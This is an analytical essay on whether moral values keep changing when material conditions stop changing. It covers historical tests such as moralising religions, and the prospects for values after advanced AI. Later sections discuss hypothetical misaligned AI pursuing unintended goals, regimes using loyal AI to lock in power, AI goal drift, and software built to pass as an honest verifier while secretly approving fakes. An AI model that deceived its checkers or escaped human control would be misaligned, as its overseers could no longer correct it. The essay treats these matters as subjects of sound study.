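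Argument and material conditions could also work like mutation and selection in biology, with reformers and prophets supplying new values and conditions filtering them. A sect that forbids its members to have children may die out however well it argues its case. Even a very useful value cannot spread until someone thinks of it and persuades others. On this account, argument matters more when a society can hold many different values without suffering for it.

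### Holding conditions constant

Suppose that societies' energy supplies, technology, security and rewards for conduct stay the same for several centuries. Selection among societies would continue for a while, because some would start with values poorly suited to their conditions. Better-suited values would spread until nearly every society held them, which could take thousands of years if their advantage were small. After that, selection would mostly keep values where they were.

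Values that made no difference to a society's success would drift at random. If 3 of 100 equally successful societies hold such a value, and each is equally likely to be the one that all later societies descend from or copy, the value has a 3% chance of ending up everywhere. Rules about dress might drift this way, but a ban on women working probably would not, because it would make a modern country poorer.

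Selection might also never reach a stable state, since the success of a value can depend on what everyone else values. Trusting people may have an advantage until there are so many of them that cheats prosper. Suspicion then works better until cheating becomes rare and trust regains its advantage. Values could cycle like this indefinitely without any change in technology or wealth.

Incentives within a society would act faster and stop sooner, because people who have adapted to the existing rewards have no reason to adapt further. Upbringing would add a delay. Suppose a population has 60 adult year-groups of equal size, aged 20 to 79, and nobody's values change after childhood. In the existing groups, 20% of people support equal rights for women. Among people raised in new conditions, 80% do. Each year a new group turns 20 and the oldest group dies, so after *t* years average support is

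20% × (60 − *t*)/60 + 80% × *t*/60 = (20 + *t*)%.

Support reaches 50%, halfway through the eventual change, after 30 years. It reaches 80% after 60 years and then stays there. If values depend on conditions in early childhood, both points come about 20 years later, because the first children raised in the new conditions have to become adults.

The delay could be much longer if parents pass on their own values. Buchanan and Powell give the example of Scotch-Irish livestock herders, who were the main settlers of the American South. Herders often live in lawless areas, where a violent response deters thieves, and they tend to value toughness and honour. These values were slow to change in the South even in the twentieth century, when they were arguably no longer useful. Suppose each generation moves only halfway from its parents' values to the values its conditions favour. A gap of 60 percentage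 points then shrinks to 30, 15, 7.5 and about 4 over four generations. If conditions stopped changing today, values could keep adjusting to past changes for a century or so.

Moral argument theory predicts change even in a society that has long since adapted to its conditions. Strimling and colleagues assume that the arguments themselves stay the same, so the forecast depends on where their model comes to rest. As before, *P* and *L* are the shares of all people and of liberals who hold the advantaged opinion, *q* is the liberal share of the population, *d* and *s* are the chances of hearing an argument and of being persuaded by it, and *a* is the argument advantage. If we add the changes among liberals and conservatives, weighted by the size of each group, most of the terms cancel and leave

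change in *P* = *d* × *s* × *q* × *a* × *L* × (1 − *P*).

The right-hand side represents liberals who hold the opinion, hear an argument against it and keep it only because of the argument advantage. All other gains and losses cancel out across the population.

None of these quantities can be negative, so support for the advantaged opinion never falls. It stops growing only when *L* is 0 or *P* is 1. If some conservatives hold the opinion but no liberals do, liberals will hear it defended and some will adopt it, so *L* soon rises above 0. Support can therefore stay constant only if nobody holds the opinion or everybody does. Only complete agreement is stable, because any few new dissenters will change their minds again. If nobody holds the opinion, a few new supporters are enough to start it spreading, provided the population is so large that chance does not matter.

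The last opponents take a long time to persuade. With the values from the earlier example (*d* = 0.2, *s* = 0.5, *q* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.4), about 2% of the remaining opponents change their minds at each step near the end, so their number halves about every 34 steps.

Once everyone agrees, public opinion can move again only if a new issue or argument appears. Material change has often supplied new issues. Strimling and colleagues cite unmarried couples living together, which caused scandal when it began in Stockholm in the mid-1800s. One explanation for the practice is that getting married had become more expensive. If conditions stopped changing, fewer such issues would arise, but people could still find new arguments against old practices, as the Quakers did with slavery and vegetarians have done with eating meat.

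If wealth merely permits reasoning, values would keep changing even under constant conditions. They would stop changing only when people had no more mistakes to correct, or had reached the values that reflection leads them to. On Buchanan and Powell's account, the change could also reverse, because a false belief in outside threats can spread in a safe society. They think further progress towards inclusion is not inevitable, and perhaps not even probable.

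| Account | What happens while conditions stay constant | What would end or restart the change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among societies | The best-suited values spread, perhaps over thousands of years, then mostly stay in place while values that cost nothing drift | New conditions, or a new value that works better |
| Incentives | Values settle once people have adapted to existing rewards | New rewards |
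| Upbringing | Values adjust over about 60 years, or longer if parents pass on old ones | New conditions in childhood |
| Moral argument theory | The favoured side of each issue wins everyone over, then opinion stops moving | New issues or new arguments |
| Wealth or safety permits reasoning | Values can keep changing, possibly in both directions | Poverty, danger or limits on debate would end it |
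| Argument supplies values and conditions filter them | Values keep changing within fixed limits | New conditions would move the limits |

Nearly all of these accounts allow values to keep changing for several decades after conditions stop changing, so a test must cover centuries.

### Moralising religions as a test

Energy use and technology changed slowly by modern standards before 1800, yet Christianity, Buddhism and Islam spread across much of Europe and Asia. In these moralising religions, a god or an impersonal force such as karma rewards and punishes people for how they treat each other. If they arose and spread without any change in material conditions, that would suggest argument can change values by itself.

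In *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions* (2015), Baumard, Hyafil, Morris and colleagues argue that a material shift, rising affluence, led to similar movements that valued self-discipline. These movements, including Buddhism, Jainism, Daoism, Stoicism and Second Temple Judaism, appeared between about 500 and 300 BCE in the eastern Mediterranean, the Ganges valley, and the Yangtze and Yellow River valleys. Karl Jaspers called this period the Axial Age, as Whitehouse, François and colleagues recount in *Was There Ever an Axial Age?*.

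According to Patheos' *Wealth and enlightenment in the ancient world* (2015), Baumard and colleagues compared the three regions with others, including Egypt, Mesopotamia, Mesoamerica and the Andes. They used estimates of energy capture, state population and area, and the size of the main city. In the three regions, energy capture rose exceptionally fast just before the new movements appeared. Scientific American's *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?* puts the threshold at about 20,000 kilocalories per person per day, well within Morris's range for farmers. On this view, affluence changed people's values without any change in their main source of energy.

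According to the summary in Cognition and Culture's *What Explains the Emergence of Moralizing Religions?*, economic development accounted for the timing of the movements, and political complexity and population size did not. Baumard and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation, in which people who cannot count on having enough benefit from taking what they can, by force if necessary, while people who live comfortably gain more from self-control and cooperation. They also discuss literacy and city life as possible links between affluence and religion.

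In *Does Affluence Lead to Asceticism?*, Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, praised the study for following each region over time and comparing rival theories. But he objected that it treated each region as simply having or lacking an Axial breakthrough, and that it left out Egypt and Zoroastrianism, an ancient Persian religion. He also considered Morris's energy estimates for this period much less reliable than the study implied. With only three breakthroughs among eight regions, reclassifying one or two regions could change the result.

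In a comment on Turchin's post, the anthropologist Scott Atran asked why, if affluence produced moralising religion, the poorest people and societies today are the most concerned with it. A religion could outlast the conditions that gave rise to it, but this does not explain why poor people hold to it more than rich people do. The evolutionary biologist Bernard Crespi told Scientific American that religion may instead make people richer by helping them cooperate.

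Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, used a larger database, Seshat, which records features of past societies at 100-year intervals. They scored each society on seven features of moralising religion, such as whether punishment is certain and applies to rulers. A society with all seven scored 1, and each missing feature halved the score. Egypt reached a high score nearly 2,000 years before any other region in the sample, and most regions did so only after 1 CE. The late cases could still fit the affluence theory, because those regions may have become affluent later or copied their neighbours. Egypt is harder to explain, because Baumard and colleagues counted it among the regions without a breakthrough.

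Turchin and colleagues then tested what predicted a society's score a century later. Apart from its existing score, the strongest predictors were cavalry and farm productivity, each with a standardised coefficient of 0.095, followed by military technology at 0.052. The effect of farm productivity was strongest at middle levels. This gives some support to the idea that material abundance mattered, but they say their results can neither support nor reject the psychological explanation. They favour war as the main cause, because societies that cooperated well were more likely to survive it. They also accept that the real cause may be something that tends to accompany war, and that there is little direct evidence that militarisation makes people believe in moral punishment by gods.

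The psychological explanation has other difficulties. In farming societies, population growth and powerful elites usually absorbed the gains from better farming, so most people were no better off even when their society became richer. To look for the effect in individuals, Purzycki, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Material security, life history, and moralistic religions*, asked 592 people in eight societies, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania and Hindus in Mauritius, whether they worried about running short of food in the next month. Those who felt secure were not reliably more likely to believe that their gods cared about theft, deceit and murder, or that the gods knew about such acts and punished them. However, many of these people belonged to centuries-old religions. Their present food supply may have little effect on beliefs they learned from their parents, even if affluence helped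 create those beliefs.

In another large comparison, Carlos Botero and others studied almost 600 societies described by anthropologists and found nearly the opposite of what Baumard and colleagues found. *Why did doctrinal religions first appear in the Northern Subtropical Zone?* reports their finding that religious moral codes were more common where resources were scarce and the climate was unstable. Turchin and colleagues point out that such data describe each society at only one time, so they cannot show how it changed. Still, these mixed results leave the affluence threshold unproven at best.

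Even if the threshold is rejected, conditions were still changing. Nomads north of the Black Sea began using cavalry effectively in war around 1000 BCE, and farming societies near the steppe had to raise much larger armies to survive. The rise of moralising religions therefore cannot show what argument can do by itself. The findings about war also fit Buchanan and Powell's theory better than one might expect. According to Turchin, the new religions extended moral concern beyond a person's own people to everyone of the same faith. A threatened society could use such a religion to unite more people against outsiders without becoming any kinder to them.

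The period after these religions were established is a better test. Turchin and colleagues found that the religions usually outlasted the states that first adopted them, so people kept the beliefs through large changes in their political and material circumstances. Turchin also describes the new religions as strongly egalitarian. Yet Morris told Wiblin and Harris that 500 years ago people nearly everywhere still thought it right for some to rule over the rest. Egalitarian teachings therefore circulated among farmers for about 2,000 years without ending their belief in rank. This is what one would expect if conditions filter the values that argument supplies. Preachers could change whom people worshipped and whom they counted as brothers, but they could not end a hierarchy that farming societies rewarded or that rulers could enforce.

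These centuries make the timing of value change even harder for moral argument theory to explain, because at the pace of change measured in recent surveys, an opinion favoured by argument would have won over nearly everyone within a few centuries. If argument needs literacy, security and freedom of speech to work that fast, it might achieve much more in today's rich countries than it did among medieval peasants, even if nothing else changed. There is no historical test of this, because no society has yet stayed both rich and materially unchanged for centuries.

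## Whether competition would still shape values after advanced AI

Advanced AI might create a rich society whose material conditions have stopped changing, but this could mean three different things. AI could end scarcity, by making food, shelter and comfort so cheap that nobody has to worry about them. It could end technological change, once AI systems have found nearly every useful invention. It could also end competition between groups, if one government or alliance used AI to become too strong for anyone to challenge.

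Any of these could happen without the other two. Two rival powers could be very rich and spend most of their wealth on weapons against each other. Technology could stop improving in a world of poor and hostile states. A world government could end competition between countries while many of its subjects went hungry.

For now, AI is changing material conditions without stabilising them. The International Energy Agency, for example, expects data centres to use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as they did in the mid-2020s.

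### What might follow fossil-fuel values

Morris told Wiblin and Harris that the West now scores about 1,000 points on his index of social development, and that the score would reach about 5,000 by the early 2100s if it kept rising as it did in the twentieth century. He concluded that the next hundred years could change human life more than the last hundred thousand did. He presented this as an extrapolation that assumes other things stay equal.

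Morris does not claim to know which values a world with advanced AI would reward. Many people in China think authoritarian governments will make the best use of AI and green energy, and Morris says nobody knows whether they are right, just as nobody in 1720 knew that democracy would suit industry. If China became successful enough, other countries might copy its values, as they copied Britain's in the nineteenth century. Morris also wondered what would happen if algorithms came to make better decisions than politicians or voters, since giving everyone a say might then seem to lead to worse decisions.

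In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who thinks that people who can engineer their own desires will have to ask what they want to want. Morris thinks the real question is what people will want, whether or not they want to want it. His answer is that each age gets the thought it needs. This predicts almost nothing about values after advanced AI until somebody can say what the age of AI will need.

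Competition between countries could still shape people's values even if advanced AI ended scarcity. Without scarcity, people might hold values that the struggle to survive had not distorted. Most people in rich countries already give little thought to finding water, light or warmth, which took up much of a farmer's day. If AI made everything else as easy to get, they could do what they thought right without giving up much. Christine Korsgaard's view that farming distorted people's moral beliefs suggests a similar hope. But if a neighbouring country grew faster by dropping its scruples, even a country free from hunger might have to follow or accept a shrinking share of the world.

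### A future that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Whether a future counts as evolutionary depends on what the most powerful actors would have chosen beforehand, because people who grow up in it will probably approve of it, as Morris's peasants approved of kings.

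The main historical example is the origin of farming, which spread because farmers outnumbered foragers and tended to win fights over land. Yet early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody chose it for humanity. The evidence that foragers would have refused to farm is indirect. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he concedes that no memoirs survive from early farmers saying they had not wanted to farm.

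Something similar could happen to digital minds, if people build them and let them compete for work. Their owners could copy the most productive ones and edit out whatever did not help. Over many rounds of copying, these minds might lose their interest in music, for example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that they could even stop being conscious, if consciousness turned out to be useless for the job. Space settlement might have a similar effect, because settlers who use everything they find to build more ships will claim more territory than settlers who stop to enjoy what they have.

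However, rich countries today do many things that put them at a disadvantage. For instance, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. The economist Robin Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", in which economies grow faster than populations and people can have beliefs and habits that don't help them survive. Assadi gives two reasons why this period may not last.

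If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, but the population might keep growing. Suppose that output levels off when everyone has a thousand times what they need to live. Ten doublings of the population would use up the whole surplus, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Humans who doubled their numbers every 25 years would take 250 years to do this, but digital minds that doubled every month would take ten months. Ending scarcity may therefore require someone to enforce a limit on copying.

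The other reason is technological change. New technology now arrives so quickly that the habits best suited to one kind have no time to spread before the next replaces it. If technology stopped changing while competition continued, the most competitive values would have enough time to spread, so fixing conditions in this sense could make selection stronger.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban practices that help those who adopt them but that hardly anyone wants to spread. Countries might form such a government voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15% today to 95%.

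Strong coordination could achieve the same thing without a world government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots, moved along by one each day, and enforced the rules themselves. Nations did something comparable when they agreed to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals. In future, rivals might jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software that appeared to verify nuclear warheads honestly but secretly approved fakes.

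The remaining condition is a strong advantage for defence, which would let a group ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders could keep foraging for thousands of years after farmers took over the mainland, because nobody had ships good enough to reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

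P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. A person who gives each condition an even chance gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. To get below 1%, she would have to think each condition nearly 80% likely. The figure also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. Assadi does not defend any particular number, and argues only that nobody should dismiss the possibility.

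The calculation is conditional, because competition might continue without changing anyone's values much. In that case, all three conditions could fail and people could still get a future they wanted. The remedies also have dangers. A world government could become a tyranny, and Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that such a tyranny might be unusually stable. Its rulers would see no better way of life abroad, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival.

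### Whether values must help in competition

Competition selects values only if some values help their holders more than others do. Advanced AI might remove that advantage. According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI of almost any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal. Suppose one AI works for an order of monks and another for a would-be conqueror. Both could work out that they need money, computers and defences, and use the same methods to get them. The monks would then do as well as the conqueror but use what they gained differently. In a version of this argument that Assadi traces to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, groups compete as hard as anyone until they are safe and only then live by their values.

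AI could also keep the same goal for far longer than people can. Human values change partly because older people die and are replaced by younger people with different values. An AI need not age, and its operators could check copies of it for errors and restore an earlier version if its goals drifted.

But the orthogonality thesis is only a claim that such AI systems are possible, and some goals may be harder to preserve than others. A group that cares what its AI systems value has to check each new version before relying on it, while a group that will accept any powerful successor can skip the check. Suppose the two groups start at the same size, and checking makes the careful group 1% smaller relative to the careless one with each new version. After 500 versions, the careful group will be less than 1% of the careless group's size, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007. The careless group might also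 ruin itself with a faulty system, so carelessness would not always win, but even a small difference in growth would matter if the competition went on long enough.

People also cannot postpone acting on many moral values until competition ends. Monks can put off building a monastery for a century, but a society that opposes forced labour violates its values if it uses forced labour in the meantime. Values are therefore easiest to separate from competition when they concern how to spend wealth, and hardest when they limit how to acquire it. Most of the values that abolitionists and feminists fought for are limits of this kind.

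Weapons raise the same problem. Morris told Wiblin and Harris that if robot fighter planes decide in nanoseconds and planes with human pilots need milliseconds, a country that insists on human pilots will lose. He knew of nobody who had ever restrained a new technology this way. Wiblin answered that the great powers have slowed the spread of chemical and biological weapons, perhaps because cheap weapons would help weaker countries most. If so, competitors can sometimes keep to a moral limit, but mainly when it also suits the strongest of them.

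### When institutions stop needing people

Competition could also change values by changing what institutions need from people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures now serve human interests partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people to work, fight and pay taxes. A government that treats its citizens badly enough therefore weakens itself. If AI takes over the work, people may still vote and shop, but that dependence will end. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies will have little financial reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or satisfied.

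This loss of influence could be relative, where people keep getting richer while their share of control over society shrinks, or absolute, where they can no longer secure even what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in others, because people with less economic power would find it harder to influence politics and culture.

On materialist accounts, egalitarian values would lose much of their support after advanced AI. Morris thinks industrial economies favour equality because they need capable workers from every background and customers with money to spend. Doepke and Tertilt argue that fathers came to favour women's rights because industry had begun to reward education. Neither reason would apply if machines did all the skilled work.

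The main economic motive for slavery would disappear too, since nobody needs to force people to do what a machine does more cheaply. A materialist should therefore expect powerful people to be more likely to become indifferent to everyone else than to exploit their labour. But slaveholders also used slaves for sex and as household servants, as Christopher Brown pointed out, and some people might still want to dominate others even when machines are cheap. It is also unclear how soon values would follow the new incentives. Beliefs about women's work have lasted for generations after the plough fell out of use, so beliefs in equality might last just as long after people stop working in factories and offices.

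In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts part of this argument. Cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that limit would no longer apply once AI made human labour obsolete. But he thinks the convincing versions of the theory depend on either AI that does not do what people intend or a few people gaining most of the power. Otherwise, people could live on investments managed by AI advisers, and governments could tax AI and share the proceeds.

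One answer is that such income is less secure than it looks. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments depends on whoever enforces property rights and collects taxes. Control can also become a formality, as in Britain, where governments still act in the king's name although he decides very little. The comparison is imperfect because the Crown lost much of its power through civil war and revolution, and the kings involved knew they were losing it.

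Which side is right may not matter much for the future of egalitarian values. If a few people controlled AI that obeyed them perfectly, they would need everyone else's work no more than disobedient machines would. Davidson may be right that this is a problem of concentrated power, but equality would still have lost its economic support.

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, think that future AI systems will solve the problem if they are aligned, and that humanity is doomed anyway if they are not. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* replies that one must ask how people would come to have aligned systems. Companies and governments will probably build them, and by then ordinary people may already have little influence over either.

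*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people slowly lose control. That assumption is open to doubt because millions of people who lost their jobs would still have votes for a time, and could use them to slow AI down or secure a share of its profits. Their chances would be best early, while employers and armies still needed many of them.

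### AI that enforces cooperation

One response to competitive pressure is to build AI systems with moral limits, but the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that these may lose out to systems with fewer limits. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, people adopt moral AI because its limits are useful, and its success then reduces the number of people who want it.

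The model uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect. In the paper's example, each person gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 units of satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they prefer to cooperate if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to do the same. Nobody can see another person's type.

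Suppose that 40% of the population are conditional cooperators. Without AI, they cannot be confident enough that the other person will cooperate, so everybody defects and gets a payoff of 1. Now suppose each person chooses an AI to act for them, and the other side can see which AI they chose. The moral AI can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. A conditional cooperator who chooses the moral AI has shown that she will cooperate, and other conditional cooperators will cooperate in return. Selfish people always choose the unconstrained AI and defect.

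Let *x* be the share of conditional cooperators. If nobody else has adopted the moral AI, a conditional cooperator who adopts it gains 5 units when she meets another of her type, because mutual cooperation is worth 6 to her and mutual defection is worth 1. She loses 1 when she meets a selfish person, because she gets 0 instead of 1. Adopting it is therefore worthwhile if 5*x* > 1 − *x*, or *x* > 1/6. The general cutoff is (P − S)/(R + *b* − S), where R, P and S are the payoffs 3, 1 and 0, and *b* is the extra satisfaction.

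The table applies the formulas of Ao and Wu to their example. The payoffs leave out the extra satisfaction.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them who use moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 17% (one sixth) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the start, moral AI makes both types better off, but selfish people gain more because they can exploit its users. In the model, whichever type gets the higher payoff slowly becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from 40% towards one sixth, and the use of moral AI falls to zero, so everyone defects again. Without moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40%, because both types would have received the same payoff.

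Small imperfections change where the decline in conditional cooperators stops. If people can see each other's AI only 80% of the time, moral AI is less useful, and conditional cooperators stop adopting it once their share falls to about 21%. If the moral AI's limits fail 10% of the time, it is more attractive because its users sometimes get the chance to defect. Conditional cooperators then keep using it until their share falls to about 16%, so a safeguard that sometimes fails reduces cooperative preferences more than a perfect one does.

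The exception is when people can see which AI the other side uses and then refuse to deal with them. Everyone might then choose the moral AI and turn away anyone who did not. Selfish people would go along with this because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Both types would get 3, and the decline of conditional cooperators would stop. But selfish people still do better in other possible outcomes, and Ao and Wu prove that conditional cooperators never do better in any of them, so in this model refusal can at most stop their decline.

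People can usually choose whom they do business with, so the exception may describe ordinary markets better than the main model. The model's moral AI is also unusually naive, because it cooperates even with an opponent that is free to cheat. An AI that cooperated only with others under the same limits would be much harder to exploit.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that preferences spread when they earn people more. This could hold if people imitated the successful, or if richer parents raised more children, but rich countries have smaller families than poor ones. The model also leaves out persuasion, so nobody in it becomes more cooperative because someone gave them a reason to.

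## Whether moral argument would continue under human-led lock-in

A group that used AI to defeat its rivals could also use it to stay in control for a very long time. In human-led lock-in, that group consists of people whose AI systems do what they intend. The alternative is control by a misaligned AI, which pursues goals nobody intended. One argument for preferring human control, even by people with bad values, runs as follows:

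1. Human values stay open to change, so people with mistaken values may later correct them.
2. The goals of a misaligned AI would not be open in this way.
3. Human control therefore keeps a chance of later correction that control by a misaligned AI would close off.

Matthew Barnett described part of this argument in February 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. One of his guesses about why others in the movement prioritized AI safety over faster AI development was that they thought humans were more likely than AIs to respond to moral arguments and settle on something like ideal values. He called this wishful thinking. But the argument can rest on a weaker claim, that even a small chance of correction is better than none. It still requires people to stay open to moral argument for as long as the lock-in lasts, and some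 of the resulting change to be for the better.

### Where the openness came from

The main evidence that human values are open is that they have changed a great deal, but material conditions were changing at the same time. If new energy sources, technologies and rivalries caused most of the change in values, values may stop changing a few generations after material conditions stabilize.

*Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025), part of MacAskill's series *Better Futures*, gives three possible explanations for the spread of liberal values, none of which implies further progress. The spread may have been a single wave that could easily have gone another way, for instance if Germany had won the Second World War. Industrial societies may have rewarded liberal values, but that reward could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Or countries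 may have grown alike because conformity made trade easier and war less likely.

Outside pressure can change sincere beliefs as well as conduct. The Mormon Church once treated polygamy as a defining practice, and the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A world government would face no such outside pressure. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly thinks democracy came from competition between nations rather than from moral enlightenment, according to Wiblin's summary of their interview.

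If moral argument caused most of the change, openness could outlast the competition, but only while people are free to argue and those in power can be persuaded. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) cites the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. A crusade that began in 1209 killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill adds that moral progress often depends on pressure to justify one's views against opposing arguments. A dictator would not face that pressure and would not have to hear those arguments.

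The victims of some wrongs also cannot argue for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill credit much past progress to groups that protested, went on strike and persuaded others on their own behalf. Chickens cannot do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain. Even if argument caused most past progress, it may not bring about the progress that remains.

A commenter in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, an EA Forum discussion of a paper by Leonard Dung, doubts that humans are special in this respect. The commenter thinks changes in human values probably followed from deeper causes such as economic growth and globalisation. If culture can reshape people that easily, the commenter argues, they resemble AI systems, which training data can also reshape. This is a problem for the openness argument, because people whose values depend on their surroundings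 are open mainly to influence from whoever controls those surroundings.

### How AI could remove the sources of change

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) why no government has yet lasted indefinitely. They assume a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The table lists four past sources of instability and how AGI could remove each.

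| Source of instability | Past example | How AGI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | Medicine could end ageing, and AI systems do not age |
| Technological and social change that favours new values | Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread | Inventions would eventually run out, and a dominant group could keep its lead until then |
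| Rebellion | Soldiers supported coups or let them happen | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and police |

Bryan Caplan thinks leadership succession was by far the largest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power for other reasons. Ending ageing might have a larger effect on public opinion, which changes partly because younger generations replace older ones.

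A regime that wanted to last would also have to stop its values from changing by accident. Digital storage makes part of this easy. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03%, and with five it is about 0.001%. This assumes the errors are independent, so the regime would have to keep the copies far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

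An AI may stop acting on a value it has stored, because it also has to learn new things, and learning may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an untouched copy of the original system whenever a hard case comes up, or having many copies with different experiences vote. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means. If these methods failed, a very cautious regime could forbid any philosophical inquiry that might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about preventing this drift than about storing information, but they think it more likely than not that a regime could practically eliminate it. They argue only that such stability is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to want it.

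MacAskill adds that rulers could decide what their subjects value. After AGI, people will probably design most new minds and may be able to choose their children's preferences. Citizens might then approve of a dictatorship because someone had designed them to, which would make surveillance unnecessary. Parents in a free society could cause a milder version of this problem by making sure their children share the morals of the day. People could also edit their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable.

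A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one. The regime then has about an 81% chance of never falling. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, its chance of lasting 440 years would be below 1%.

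These technologies weaken the contrast between people and machines that the openness argument depends on. Rulers who have stopped ageing, designed their subjects and handed enforcement to loyal AI systems could be about as hard to persuade as a misaligned AI.

### Choosing to leave room for reflection

Finnveden and colleagues reply that values can still change under a stable institution. The institution could resist all change except through a few processes its founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For example, it could prevent coups and conquest while letting voters rewrite any law. A society could also make itself safe first, then discuss its values for centuries before deciding on them.

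Some protection of this kind may be necessary to keep values open. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will almost certainly do so eventually. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability of lock-in reaches 50% after about 700 years and 99% after about 4,600.

However, the people in power would have to choose this arrangement and would decide which kinds of change to endorse. Values might even stabilise before anyone had made a deliberate choice. Finnveden and colleagues think this plausible if invention has ended, people no longer die of old age, AI is easy to align with any goal, and no set of values gives its holders a competitive advantage.

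### Whether anyone could stop values from drifting

The EA Forum commenter takes almost the opposite view, arguing that civilisation has never had much central control over its values, so cultural and evolutionary forces could change them greatly even if people solved alignment. The commenter thinks future humans might have only "slightly" more control over this process than people have today. Another participant objects that groups in power could now become immortal and that digital minds would be possible. The commenter accepts that AGI makes some forms of lock-in more likely, but doubts the most radical ones and leans against aiming for them, because a society that restricted innovation might decay.

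In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik also expects values to change enormously before anything locks them in. He invents a trend toward longer tails 50 million years ago and imagines a small mammal predicting that it will continue forever. People who extrapolate from a few centuries of growing compassion may be making the same mistake. He accepts that rational agents have good reason to protect their goals. For instance, an agent that loves books would resist any change that made it enjoy burning them.

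But Tomasik thinks protecting goals will be hard. A future civilisation may consist of many interacting systems whose joint behaviour follows no single goal. AI systems are also easier to edit than human brains, so their goals could change faster. Self-improvement adds another risk, because an AI could introduce an error each time it rewrites itself. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of at least one such error in a million rewrites would be about 63%.

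Checking every version against an untouched original could catch many of these errors before they accumulate. But the original might not understand a much more capable successor well enough to judge it. Tomasik sees the same difficulty in asking a human to approve an AI's decisions, since voters already struggle to understand the policies they vote on.

Paul Christiano has suggested that the world's mix of values might remain stable even without a world government. Machines could share their owner's values more fully than children or employees do, so people who kept their share of the world's wealth would keep their share of influence. Tomasik replies that some investments fail and that coalitions can seize or redistribute wealth. Christiano accepts that actual shares could vary considerably, and claims only that they would stay the same on average.

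If Tomasik is right that goals are hard to preserve, a misaligned AI's goals might drift too, but if goals are easy to preserve, human rulers could lock in theirs. The openness argument is therefore stronger if it relies on what people and AIs would want rather than what they could do. An AI with a definite goal has a reason to protect it, whereas some people are unsure of their values and want to be able to change their minds. However, the people who end up in control may not be among them.

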